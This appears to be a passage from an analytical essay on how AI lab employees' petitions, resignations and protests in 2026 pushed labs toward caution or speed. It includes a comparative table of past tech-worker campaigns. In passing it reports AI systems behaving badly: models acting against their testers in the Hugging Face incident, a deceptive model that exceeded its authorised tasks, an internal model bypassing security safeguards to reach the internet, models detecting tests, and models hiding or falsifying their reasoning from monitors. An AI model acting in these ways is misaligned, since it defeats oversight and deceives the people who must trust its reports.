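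Zuckerberg agreed with the signers about the competitive pressure. He accepted that once AI can improve itself, a lab that doesn't devote a lot of computing power to this will fall behind. His solution was for several labs to keep up with each other while most computing power served ordinary people's goals. This might prevent one company from dominating the others, but it is a weaker answer to the Hugging Face incident, in which the models acted against the wishes of the company testing them. Zuckerberg pointed out that companies handling such attacks had used open models to repair their systems. This is a real advantage of sharing AI widely, but repairs don't prevent the initial damage. He accepted that labs should "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving system showed signs of harmful behaviour, which would require something like the tools in the petition.

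### Objections to the petition

Some critics suspected the leading labs of trying to protect their position. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a very strong open-weight model, and Huxiu describes a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who asked whether the American labs wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose. The suspicion is reasonable, since many signers own shares in their employers. But the signers came from rival companies, and a limit on the most advanced systems would first restrict the labs that build them. A cap on how capable models may be would also give smaller companies time to catch up, though an expensive licence could shut them out. The blogger thezvi supports the petition but concedes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that pacing would give some group power over the course of AI, which he treats as a reason to design the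 mechanism carefully.

Petitioning the government also lets companies carry on as before. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later Pachocki published an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend, well enough to keep scaling up at full speed (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). The signers could fairly defend continuing to build by arguing that slowing down alone would hand the lead to someone less careful, but that does not excuse doing nothing else. A lab could publicly promise to slow down if named rivals accepted the same limit and inspections. It would lose little if they refused. Schulman wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made the petition's supporters such a promise when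 it endorsed their request.

Signing also carried little risk for most employees. Those at Anthropic were agreeing with their chief executive. Management's approval may have weakened the petition as a protest, much as it did the 1969 research stoppage at MIT. The signers also made no threats, so they put no pressure on their employers. Some still felt exposed, since 267 of the first 1,134 stayed anonymous, and those at Meta were contradicting their chief executive. The petition was still useful because it showed officials that concern about losing control had spread well beyond the labs' safety teams, and it gave staff a public commitment to cite if their employers later opposed pacing.

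People who want AI development to stop think the petition asked for far too little. Some of them had already drafted a full international agreement to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone could build it safely. These critics argue that if the danger is as great as the signers said, it makes little sense to keep building while governments study how to slow down. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan it would be "insane" to hand control of AI research to a system that was not clearly aligned.

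A stronger demand would have lost many of the signatures, and governments would need much the same inspection methods to enforce a halt as a slowdown. But an international effort that takes several years to design these methods might finish after the labs have automated most of their research. By September, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work.

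### The US-China dialogue

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, two months before the petition, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, as Tian reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the talks would be about keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. On 21 July, a week before the petition, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September with Bessent leading the American side (Quartz, 2026). An adviser quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* expected modest results, such as an agreed definition of a frontier model. The petition therefore cannot have caused the dialogue, though it could have changed what the two sides discussed.

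*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in September by the think tank Center for American Progress, cited the petition and urged the two governments to discuss pacing. It recommended an emergency line for AI incidents, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, and a standing working group. It also argued that the two countries did not need to trust each other. The Chinese Communist Party might want limits for its own protection, out of fear that a hurried American lab would release something uncontrollable.

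On 8 September Bessent, the official in charge of the talks, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is the reasoning of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, and it supports the case for developing tools that would let each country check on the other. But it also suggests that the petition had not persuaded him.

After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the United States announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles the emergency line that the think tank had proposed. The Hugging Face breach gave officials an obvious reason to want such a channel even without the petition, which they do not appear to have credited. Neither country is known to have agreed to pace AI development.

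### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls they promised:

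1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and use, and that prevent it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

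The accord is voluntary. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves, and that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

If the companies keep their promises, the accord will make AI development somewhat more cautious, since outside auditors may find faults that a lab has missed or ignored. But it contains no way to slow all the companies down together, which was the purpose of the petition. It is closer to what Zuckerberg proposed in August, when he announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for its models and encouraged other labs to do something similar.

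A series of AI safety failures is a more likely cause of the accord than the petition. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as Washington's response to those failures, and Mascellino connects the promise about hacking to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. The petition may have helped by showing that the companies' own staff took the failures seriously, but no public evidence shows that it influenced the text. In early December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

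## Pressure inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and the dismissals of October 2026

The July petition asked the US government to prepare for a slowdown but asked almost nothing of the labs. That autumn, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised their employers more directly. Anthropic's chief executive largely agreed with one of them, and OpenAI staff said they had changed their company's politics. Then, at the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety.

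### A resignation that colleagues endorsed

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

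Coxon argued that the labs' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure they were under, not that it was fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. The petition's signers had described the same dilemma and stayed in their jobs. Coxon also thought that private companies should not decide on their own whether to build such systems.

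Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his stock would have vested. The company's shares began trading in November, so leaving when he did probably cost him a lot of money.

The response from people who stayed was more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is a personal guess, but the statement about the plan came from the person responsible for alignment science at the company. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that two current employees had publicly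 agreed with Coxon by 9 September. In 2024, only one current employee of any lab signed the Right to Warn letter by name.

But Coxon's supporters had no common demand, and none is known to have threatened to leave too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could therefore agree with them without giving up much. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and points out that he then published a plan to keep building. Amodei's essay called for the whole industry to pace itself. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026), many tech executives supported it, President Trump called the talk of a slowdown a "HOAX", and both labs went on training more powerful models.

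Coxon drew a lot of attention. By 13 September his posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024, by paddo's count. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But it is hard to identify any restriction that Anthropic placed on a model because Coxon left.

### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It formed in 2025 to help elect candidates friendly to the AI industry in the 2026 midterms. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that it campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation or a halt to building data centres. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised it $50 million.

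At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation that it was "so much of a distraction".

Staff probably deserve much of the credit for Brockman's concession. Some researchers had openly criticised the group. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and begins on 1 June, when the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a blog post about the company's views on AI policy. Brockman also faced a backlash outside the company. The concession was easy for OpenAI because the money was Brockman's own and no product or contract depended on it.

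The cancellation came late, five weeks before the election and after the group had already spent tens of millions of dollars. By 31 October other donors were leaving too, according to Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026). That month *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, also reported a $25 million gift from the Brockmans. The sum matches the first half of their pledge, so the report probably does not mean that Brockman changed his mind again. The cancellation indirectly favoured caution by leaving opponents of regulation with less money.

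### The bills in Illinois and California

OpenAI staff also claimed some credit for the company's support for new state laws. The Illinois legislature passed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It covers models that bring in more than $500 million a year and take enormous computing power to train. Companies must report on the risk that a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon or carry out a cyberattack (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

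The Illinois law, often called a transparency bill, mostly follows California's SB 53. It also requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). California's legislators had removed audits from SB 53 the year before.

California returned to audits on 9 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws described in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for choosing independent organisations to verify AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. These audits check whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law.

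The provisions that Xinhua lists regulate auditors but do not themselves require labs to hire one, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that labs must now submit to audits. The provisions could still matter, because qualified auditors would be available if a later law required audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California was setting its own rules while national and international standards were still developing.

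### Who changed OpenAI's mind

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, so its position had certainly shifted. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company welcomed internal debate, but its policies ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast it was advancing.

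These explanations overlap, since researchers measure what the models can do and tell the executives. Curi's sources also gave a less flattering reason, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

An OpenAI investor supported the researchers' account, telling Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best people. A few of those people had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This is better evidence than the employees' own claims because an investor has no obvious reason to exaggerate the power of staff. But nobody has described a petition or threat to resign over either state's bills, so the pressure probably came through everyday argument.

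Even if staff changed OpenAI's position, they may not have changed the laws. Legislators had already passed the California auditing measures when OpenAI backed them at the last minute, publishing a blog post in support on the day Newsom signed. The company's support may have made it easier for Newsom to sign, but he might have done so anyway, as he had signed SB 53 a year earlier.

The shift annoyed some people in Washington, who found the AI companies inconsistent. A person close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling the company an incredible partner and citing the accord it had just signed with Trump. The complaint about the researchers suggests that outsiders believed they had real influence, and it gave OpenAI's managers a reason to want less public dissent.

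### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was too deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

This was a clear step towards caution, and it came less than three weeks after Coxon resigned, but the protests may not have caused it. No petition, refusal or threat over this model is publicly known. Employees ran the tests as part of their jobs, and a company that follows its own test results is not giving in to its workers. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions.

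Staff may have had some indirect influence. A failed test delays a release only if managers act on it, and ignoring one would have been riskier in a month when researchers were publicly accusing the labs of recklessness, because employees might have resigned or gone to the press. However, nobody has shown that OpenAI's leaders considered this, and the company had other recent reasons to be careful. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The test results and security failures are enough to explain both decisions.

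The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Engineers may have fixed the problems by then, but Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had warned in September that models were getting better at noticing when people were testing them. In a passage Wright quotes, Selsam predicted that they "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", so failing an alignment test is stronger evidence than passing one.

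### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Wang had helped run a programme on how to make the case that a system is safe. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited early reports that some of it may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

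OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the Hugging Face breach independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published a detailed report in late August.

The three answered on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate explanation for each of them:

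- Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies on outside contacts, which OpenAI was still writing during the investigation.
- Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He had coordinated with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. It did not, and she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

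They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site. The site had published an article on 1 September about a technique behind the Astra models that might make them harder to monitor. Some new designs could do more of their reasoning in a form people cannot read. The three said the leak had damaged their efforts to get the companies to agree to limit such designs.

They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and not to make its models any harder to monitor. They also asked it to publicly support open discussion between its staff and outside safety groups, with clear rules for how the two may work together.

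OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the breach (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

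Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

### What remains unknown about the dismissals

Both sides could be partly right. Korbak may have been doing his job and still have sent METR something the rules did not allow. A company that holds dangerous models needs to control information about them, and it cannot easily publish the details of a breach without making the breach worse. But if OpenAI was still writing its rules, as the letter says, they were not as clear as the company claims.

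OpenAI has not said which documents were involved, who received them, or whether the three researchers broke the same rule. The researchers describe quite different events, so it is odd that the company gave one reason for all three dismissals. They obviously want to present themselves well, and no independent body has published a finding on who is right. A similar dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 was also left unresolved.

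The law may not help the three much. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to a private evaluator such as METR, and they say they were doing ordinary work with outsiders, not whistleblowing.

Wang urged colleagues to "take a stand now", and Forlini describes continued argument among the staff. OpenAI sent the staff an internal memo. But no petition, walkout or joint resignation over the dismissals is publicly known, and the oversight bodies are not known to have replied publicly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the same disagreement on 23 October. Managers' support and Microsoft job offers had strengthened the earlier revolt over Altman's dismissal, but colleagues who wanted to protest these dismissals had no known equivalent.

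The letter's first request partly overlaps with the outside audits promised in the White House accord. OpenAI signed the accord before the news of the dismissals broke, so the letter did not prompt that promise. An auditor who checks a company's controls may see far less than an evaluator with an employee's access. If staff now hesitate to speak frankly to such evaluators, OpenAI will have weakened one of the checks it promised to strengthen.

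### Anonymous warnings in November

By late November the dissent had intensified. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two labs, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared executives would put profits first.

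Mills's sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted the labs to keep their best models for internal use, and a third group wanted them to stop training new ones. Withholding models would prevent outsiders from misusing them, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Only a halt to training would directly address the fear of losing control of ever more capable systems.

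This dissent was not yet collective action. Mills's sources included people outside the companies, so it is unclear how many were employees. They published no joint demand or threat, and executives could not tell how many people would act on their fears. The sources may have stayed anonymous out of fear after the October dismissals, but people discussing secret models would have had reason to hide their names anyway.

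Not everyone inside the labs wanted more restraint, so more pressure from employees would not necessarily make the labs more cautious. Mills also reported that some Anthropic employees expected people to hand authority over to superintelligent systems safely rather than fight to keep it. Amodei rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. If this was the delay that the Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned to Mills, her article cannot have caused it, though months of argument inside the company may have contributed.

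Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. According to Lotz, Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Anthropic's waiting period was more specific, but it was short and did not bind any other lab.

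## What decided whether action led to caution or to speed

The share of staff who join a protest evidently doesn't decide by itself whether the protest pushes AI development toward caution or speed. Almost everyone at OpenAI signed the letter of November 2023, and the result favoured speed, while only about 6% of Google's workforce signed the letter against Project Maven, and the result favoured caution. A comparison of twelve episodes helps to show what does decide the direction.

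| Episode and demand | Share who signed | Executives' preference | Cost of giving way | Other supplier? | First result | After two years | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018: end the contract, never build warfare technology | About 6% | Win more defence work | $15 million and hoped-for future sales | Yes | Google let the contract lapse and wrote AI principles | Weapons pledge still in force | Caution at Google; others continued Maven |
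| Amazon's Rekognition, 2018: stop sales to police | About 0.1% | Keep selling | Not public | Yes | None | One-year pause in police use | Caution, perhaps for other reasons |
| Microsoft's HoloLens, 2019: cancel the army contract | 0.2% | Keep it | $480 million and doubt over other defence work | Probably | None | A larger contract | No effect |
| Google's ethics council, 2019: remove one member | About 2.5% | Keep the council | Very little | Not relevant | Google closed the council | No comparable council | Slightly toward speed |
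| Founding of Anthropic, around 2020: no joint demand | Seven people left | Continue OpenAI's commercial course | Not relevant | Not relevant | A new lab | A more careful lab and a faster race | Both |
| OpenAI, 2023: reinstate Altman, replace the board | 97% | Executives for, board against | The board's authority | Not relevant | Altman returned within five days | Altman still in charge | Speed |
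| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024: let leavers criticise | A few, mostly former staff | Quick retreat once exposed | Very little | Not relevant | Release for most former staff | No known reversal | Caution |
| Google DeepMind, 2024: keep its models from military users | About 5% | Keep selling | Military cloud customers | Yes | None | Weapons pledge gone, classified contract signed | No effect |
| Microsoft and Israel, 2025: end all military ties | Not known | Keep the customer | Part of one customer's business | Yes | An end to some services for one unit | Too early | Caution at Microsoft; surveillance probably continued |
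| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026: keep two red lines | A little over 1% | Sign | The contract and the Pentagon's goodwill | Yes | OpenAI signed, then amended | Too early | Slightly toward caution |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026: refuse classified work | 0.3% to 0.5% | Sign | The contract and possible retaliation | Yes | Google signed | Too early | No effect |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026: prepare ways to slow AI | About 25% at Anthropic, 4% or more at OpenAI, 0.1% at Google | OpenAI and Anthropic for, Meta's chief against | Almost nothing at first | Not relevant | Two companies' support, no slowdown | Too early | None yet |

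The percentages here use each company's headcount at the time. More than 4,000 of Google's roughly 70,000 employees signed the Maven letter, or 5.7%. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list 5,000 signers, which would make it 7.1%. At OpenAI in 2023, 747 of about 770 employees signed a letter, or 97%. In April 2026, about 600 of Google's nearly 200,000 employees signed the letter against classified work, or 0.3%. The total later reached about 1,000, or 0.5%. For the pacing petition, Korbak and colleagues give a final count of 394 signers at OpenAI, which had fewer than 10,000 staff.

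### Numbers, rare skills and somewhere to go

The number of workers taking part mattered most when it was large enough to threaten the company's ability to operate, as at OpenAI in 2023. In other cases, it was a poor predictor of success. About 5% of DeepMind's staff signed the 2024 letter and won nothing, although a similar share of Google's staff had succeeded in 2018.

The fall in the number of Google signers since 2018 may also overstate how much opposition declined. If nearly 200 signers were 5% of DeepMind in 2024, the lab had about 4,000 staff. In February 2026, about 250 of Google's AI staff signed the petition to Jeff Dean. If they all worked at DeepMind and the lab had not grown, they were about 6% of its staff. Objections may therefore have been nearly as common among the people who build Google's models as across the company during Maven, and Google still signed the deal.

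An opinion article in IPS Journal (2026) cites Hollywood writers and actors, who used strikes and collective bargaining to win rules on how studios could use AI with their scripts, voices and likenesses. Their unions could shut down production, which American tech workers can rarely do because only 1.3% of people in professional and technical services belong to a union.

Scarce skills are the best-known explanation for tech workers' power. Belfield surveyed the AI community's activism between 2013 and 2019 and checked it against conditions for success from earlier research. Some of these conditions help experts persuade policymakers, such as when an issue is new and the experts agree. Others help workers bargain, such as when their employer can't easily replace them. Belfield concluded that the AI community had succeeded because it had a shared culture and its talent was in short supply.

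Scarcity of talent is consistent with the outcomes for the nine Google engineers who refused to build a security feature and for OpenAI in 2023. It doesn't explain the outcomes at DeepMind in 2024 or Google in 2026, where the researchers were among the hardest people in the industry to replace. They had leverage but didn't threaten to use it, and a company keeps a researcher's work if they sign a letter and stay in their job.

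A threat to quit is more believable when workers have a credible place to go. Microsoft offered to hire everyone at OpenAI, so no signer had to wonder who else would leave. By 2026 a Google researcher could easily find another job, but probably at a company that had accepted the same Pentagon terms, and nobody had offered to hire a whole team. But the Maven protesters won without such an offer, so one seems necessary only for very large demands.

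### Money, managers and the cost of giving way

Financial interest helps predict which causes staff will support. Many of OpenAI's employees stood to gain from a share sale if Altman returned. When former employees opposed the company's restructuring in 2025, current staff, who might have gained from it, organised no comparable protest. Money can also end a revolt early. Lovely recounts that DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, but Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

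There are exceptions. Kokotajlo and Coxon both risked a lot of money to criticise their employers, but they acted as individuals. Hundreds of people with shares in AI companies signed the pacing petition, but it asked for preparations that would cost those companies little at first. No large group of lab employees is known to have given up a substantial part of its wealth for a more cautious policy.

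Staff are more likely to succeed when some executives agree with them. OpenAI's senior managers signed the letter for Altman, and Anthropic's leaders refused the Pentagon's terms without a staff campaign. But staff can also win without that support, as they did in 2018 when Google's managers wanted more defence work. Staff can also make it harder for executives who agree with them to change position. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's later attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

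Narrow demands were not always easier to win than broad ones. Former OpenAI employees wanted the freedom to criticise the company, and OpenAI gave way within a week. But GitHub's staff asked it to drop one contract worth about $200,000 and failed, while Microsoft's critics demanded an end to all Israeli military business and won a restriction on one unit.

McAlevey's rule that workers need high power to win costly concessions explains these cases better, if the cost includes a concession's implications for other customers. By that measure, giving up a government customer would have cost Microsoft, GitHub's owner, far more than it cost Google in 2018.

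This explanation risks being circular, because any concession can look cheap once a company has made it. A fairer test would estimate the cost beforehand, for example from how much the company already earns from similar customers. That test would have predicted the different outcomes at Google and Microsoft in 2018, but not Anthropic's refusal in 2026, which put billions of dollars at risk.

### Timing, publicity and government pressure

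Acting early helps, but less than the cases before 2018 suggest. Google had not launched Dragonfly when staff objected, and Maven was still a pilot project. In April 2018, as Belfield recounts, 50 academics announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology over a suspected project on autonomous weapons with an arms company. The boycott succeeded quickly, as the institute soon said it would not work on such weapons, though it may have given up nothing if it had never planned to build them.

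Other early protests failed. OpenAI and Google signed with the Pentagon in 2026 even though staff at both companies had objected beforehand. By contrast, OpenAI had used its exit agreements for five years before publicity ended them. Old practices can be easy to abandon if nobody's revenue depends on them.

Press attention seems to work best when reporters show that a company has hidden something or broken its own rules, as they did with Maven, the exit agreements and Microsoft's storage of Palestinian phone calls. The much larger outcry over family separation did not change Microsoft's position, and Microsoft had never hidden its contract with the immigration agency. Even exposing a contradiction may not be enough. Documents undermined Google's public account of Project Nimbus, but its contract with Israel reportedly prevented it from suspending the service.

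Government pressure can outweigh all of these factors. Google had far more to fear from officials when it signed its classified contract in 2026 than when it left Maven. Governments can also push companies toward caution, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did when OpenAI wanted to end its nonprofit's control. In both disputes, officials could penalize the company in ways its staff could not.

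### Why winning and direction have different causes

Workers tend to win when refusing them would hurt the employer more than giving way, and the conditions that affect this have little to do with safety. Refusing is more harmful when the workers are numerous, have scarce skills or have a job offer for the whole group, or when the dispute brings bad publicity. Giving way is easier when the employer does little business with the customer or its executives are sympathetic.

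Whether collective action leads to caution or to speed depends mainly on whose decision the workers overturn. The Maven protesters defeated managers who wanted to sell more AI to the military, while OpenAI's staff defeated their company's board. Both groups included people who worried about the harm AI might do. Many of the OpenAI signers may not have wanted to speed anything up, but they weakened the main body that could have slowed the company down.

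Google's ethics council fits this explanation on a much smaller scale. A petition against one member ended with Google dissolving the council, which might have criticised its products. Cautious people can also speed up AI development by adding a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI to build a safer lab.

Workers can therefore use the same leverage for caution or for speed, but they can probably win more easily when they push for speed. Staff with shares often gain when a company grows faster, and its executives and investors usually want faster growth too. At OpenAI in 2023, all three groups supported the same demand. Most of them would have to give something up if the company delayed a product or refused a customer. This is a reasonable inference from how labs pay people, but OpenAI in 2023 is the only large example of a staff revolt that removed a restraint.

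The pacing petition is a partial exception, because senior executives at competing labs supported a more cautious policy. Their support required little sacrifice from the companies and did not produce a slowdown. A government request that those companies delay a profitable model would be a better test.

### How 2026 changes earlier conclusions

In an appendix, Belfield treated employees, managers and the government as players who would all have to agree before leading AI organisations worked widely on autonomous weapons. In 2026 Google's managers and the Pentagon agreed on a contract with no enforceable ban on such weapons, even though employees objected. The employees would have had a veto only if enough of them had refused to build the models.

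Belfield did expect some of this, warning that managers and the military might come to terms and that AI would become more political. Belfield also expected consumer companies to be more sensitive to public pressure, which has held up well, since OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract after ChatGPT customers joined the protest.

*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) identified 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft, including individual resignations and leaks, from an initial set of 11,859 American newspaper articles. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, although in early 2022 MIT Technology Review described a movement of tech workers with "unprecedented momentum". Abdalla argues that successes have also become rarer, partly because companies now punish protesters more often and sign contracts that stop them from withdrawing under pressure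 from workers.

The newspaper search ended in March 2025, before the widely signed letters of 2026. Those letters show that protest had not declined permanently, at least at the frontier labs. But Google's classified contract supports Abdalla's point about success. Although workers at competing companies had become better at acting together, their employers resisted them more effectively than before.

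Abdalla also asked current and recent employees of the two companies, all of whom had taken part in protests, to compare 37 kinds of action. They repeatedly picked the most and least effective of four actions, and the most and least risky. They generally rated riskier actions as more effective, with a correlation of 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. They rated strikes and disruptive workplace protests as the riskiest and most effective forms of protest.

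These ratings record what activists believe, and only five people completed a full set. Google's 2024 sit-ins were disruptive, and they ended in about 50 dismissals and no concession. The activists also thought building a competing product had a large effect at relatively low risk. Anthropic's founding supports their view that the effect is large, but it shows that a competitor can make development faster as well as more careful.

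A failed protest may still lead to a stronger one. In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) used regression analysis and found that activism over social issues made labour activism at the same company more likely six months to a year later. They argue that tech workers who protest over social harm build solidarity and come into conflict with managers, which leads some of them to organise as employees.

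DeepMind fits this pattern closely because its London staff began trying to join a union within a year of the 2024 letter. Google had dropped its weapons pledge in the meantime, so the letter was not the only possible cause. The finding is about whether workers organise, and it doesn't show that they then win.

### Protests missing from the records

Most of what researchers know about tech-worker protests comes from cases that made the news. Boag and colleagues criticised Belfield for relying on a handful of famous examples and for not explaining why some campaigns succeed and others fail. Their own, broader study sorted 150 actions using a political scientist's list of 198 methods of nonviolent protest. This shows what workers tried but not how often each method worked, and the three campaigns they described in detail all succeeded.

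Nedzhvetskaya and Tan drew their 25 AI-related actions from more than 300 in the Collective Action in Tech archive. The archive's maintainers searched for news articles in which words such as "petition" or "strike" appeared within 25 words of terms such as "employee". They also invited the public to add missing cases, but only about 5% of entries came from the public.

The gaps could bias conclusions in either direction. Reporters may never hear about a petition that managers ignore, which makes protest look more successful than it is. Managers may also quietly drop a project because they expect staff to object, which makes workers look weaker than they are. Even a recorded result can be hard to interpret. In 2020, according to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, Microsoft employees who had witnessed or suffered police violence asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft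 ignored the demand but soon afterwards banned police from using its facial recognition software.

Examples of staff acting together for speed are particularly hard to find. Earlier ones, such as the Argonne scientists who worked double shifts in 1969 and the physicists who organised in favour of Star Wars, were small. Since 2018, the letter supporting Altman has been the only prominent case at a frontier lab. There is no well-known letter in which lab employees demanded more defence work or opposed an AI safety law.

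This doesn't prove that nearly all tech workers want caution. Workers who want to build faster or sell to the military seldom need to petition, because their managers are usually trying to do so already. Companies, trade associations and wealthy donors also lobby against regulation on their behalf. The archive undercounts support for these goals further because it excludes any action that management initiated, such as a letter that executives organised in favour of a military contract, even if thousands of employees signed it willingly.

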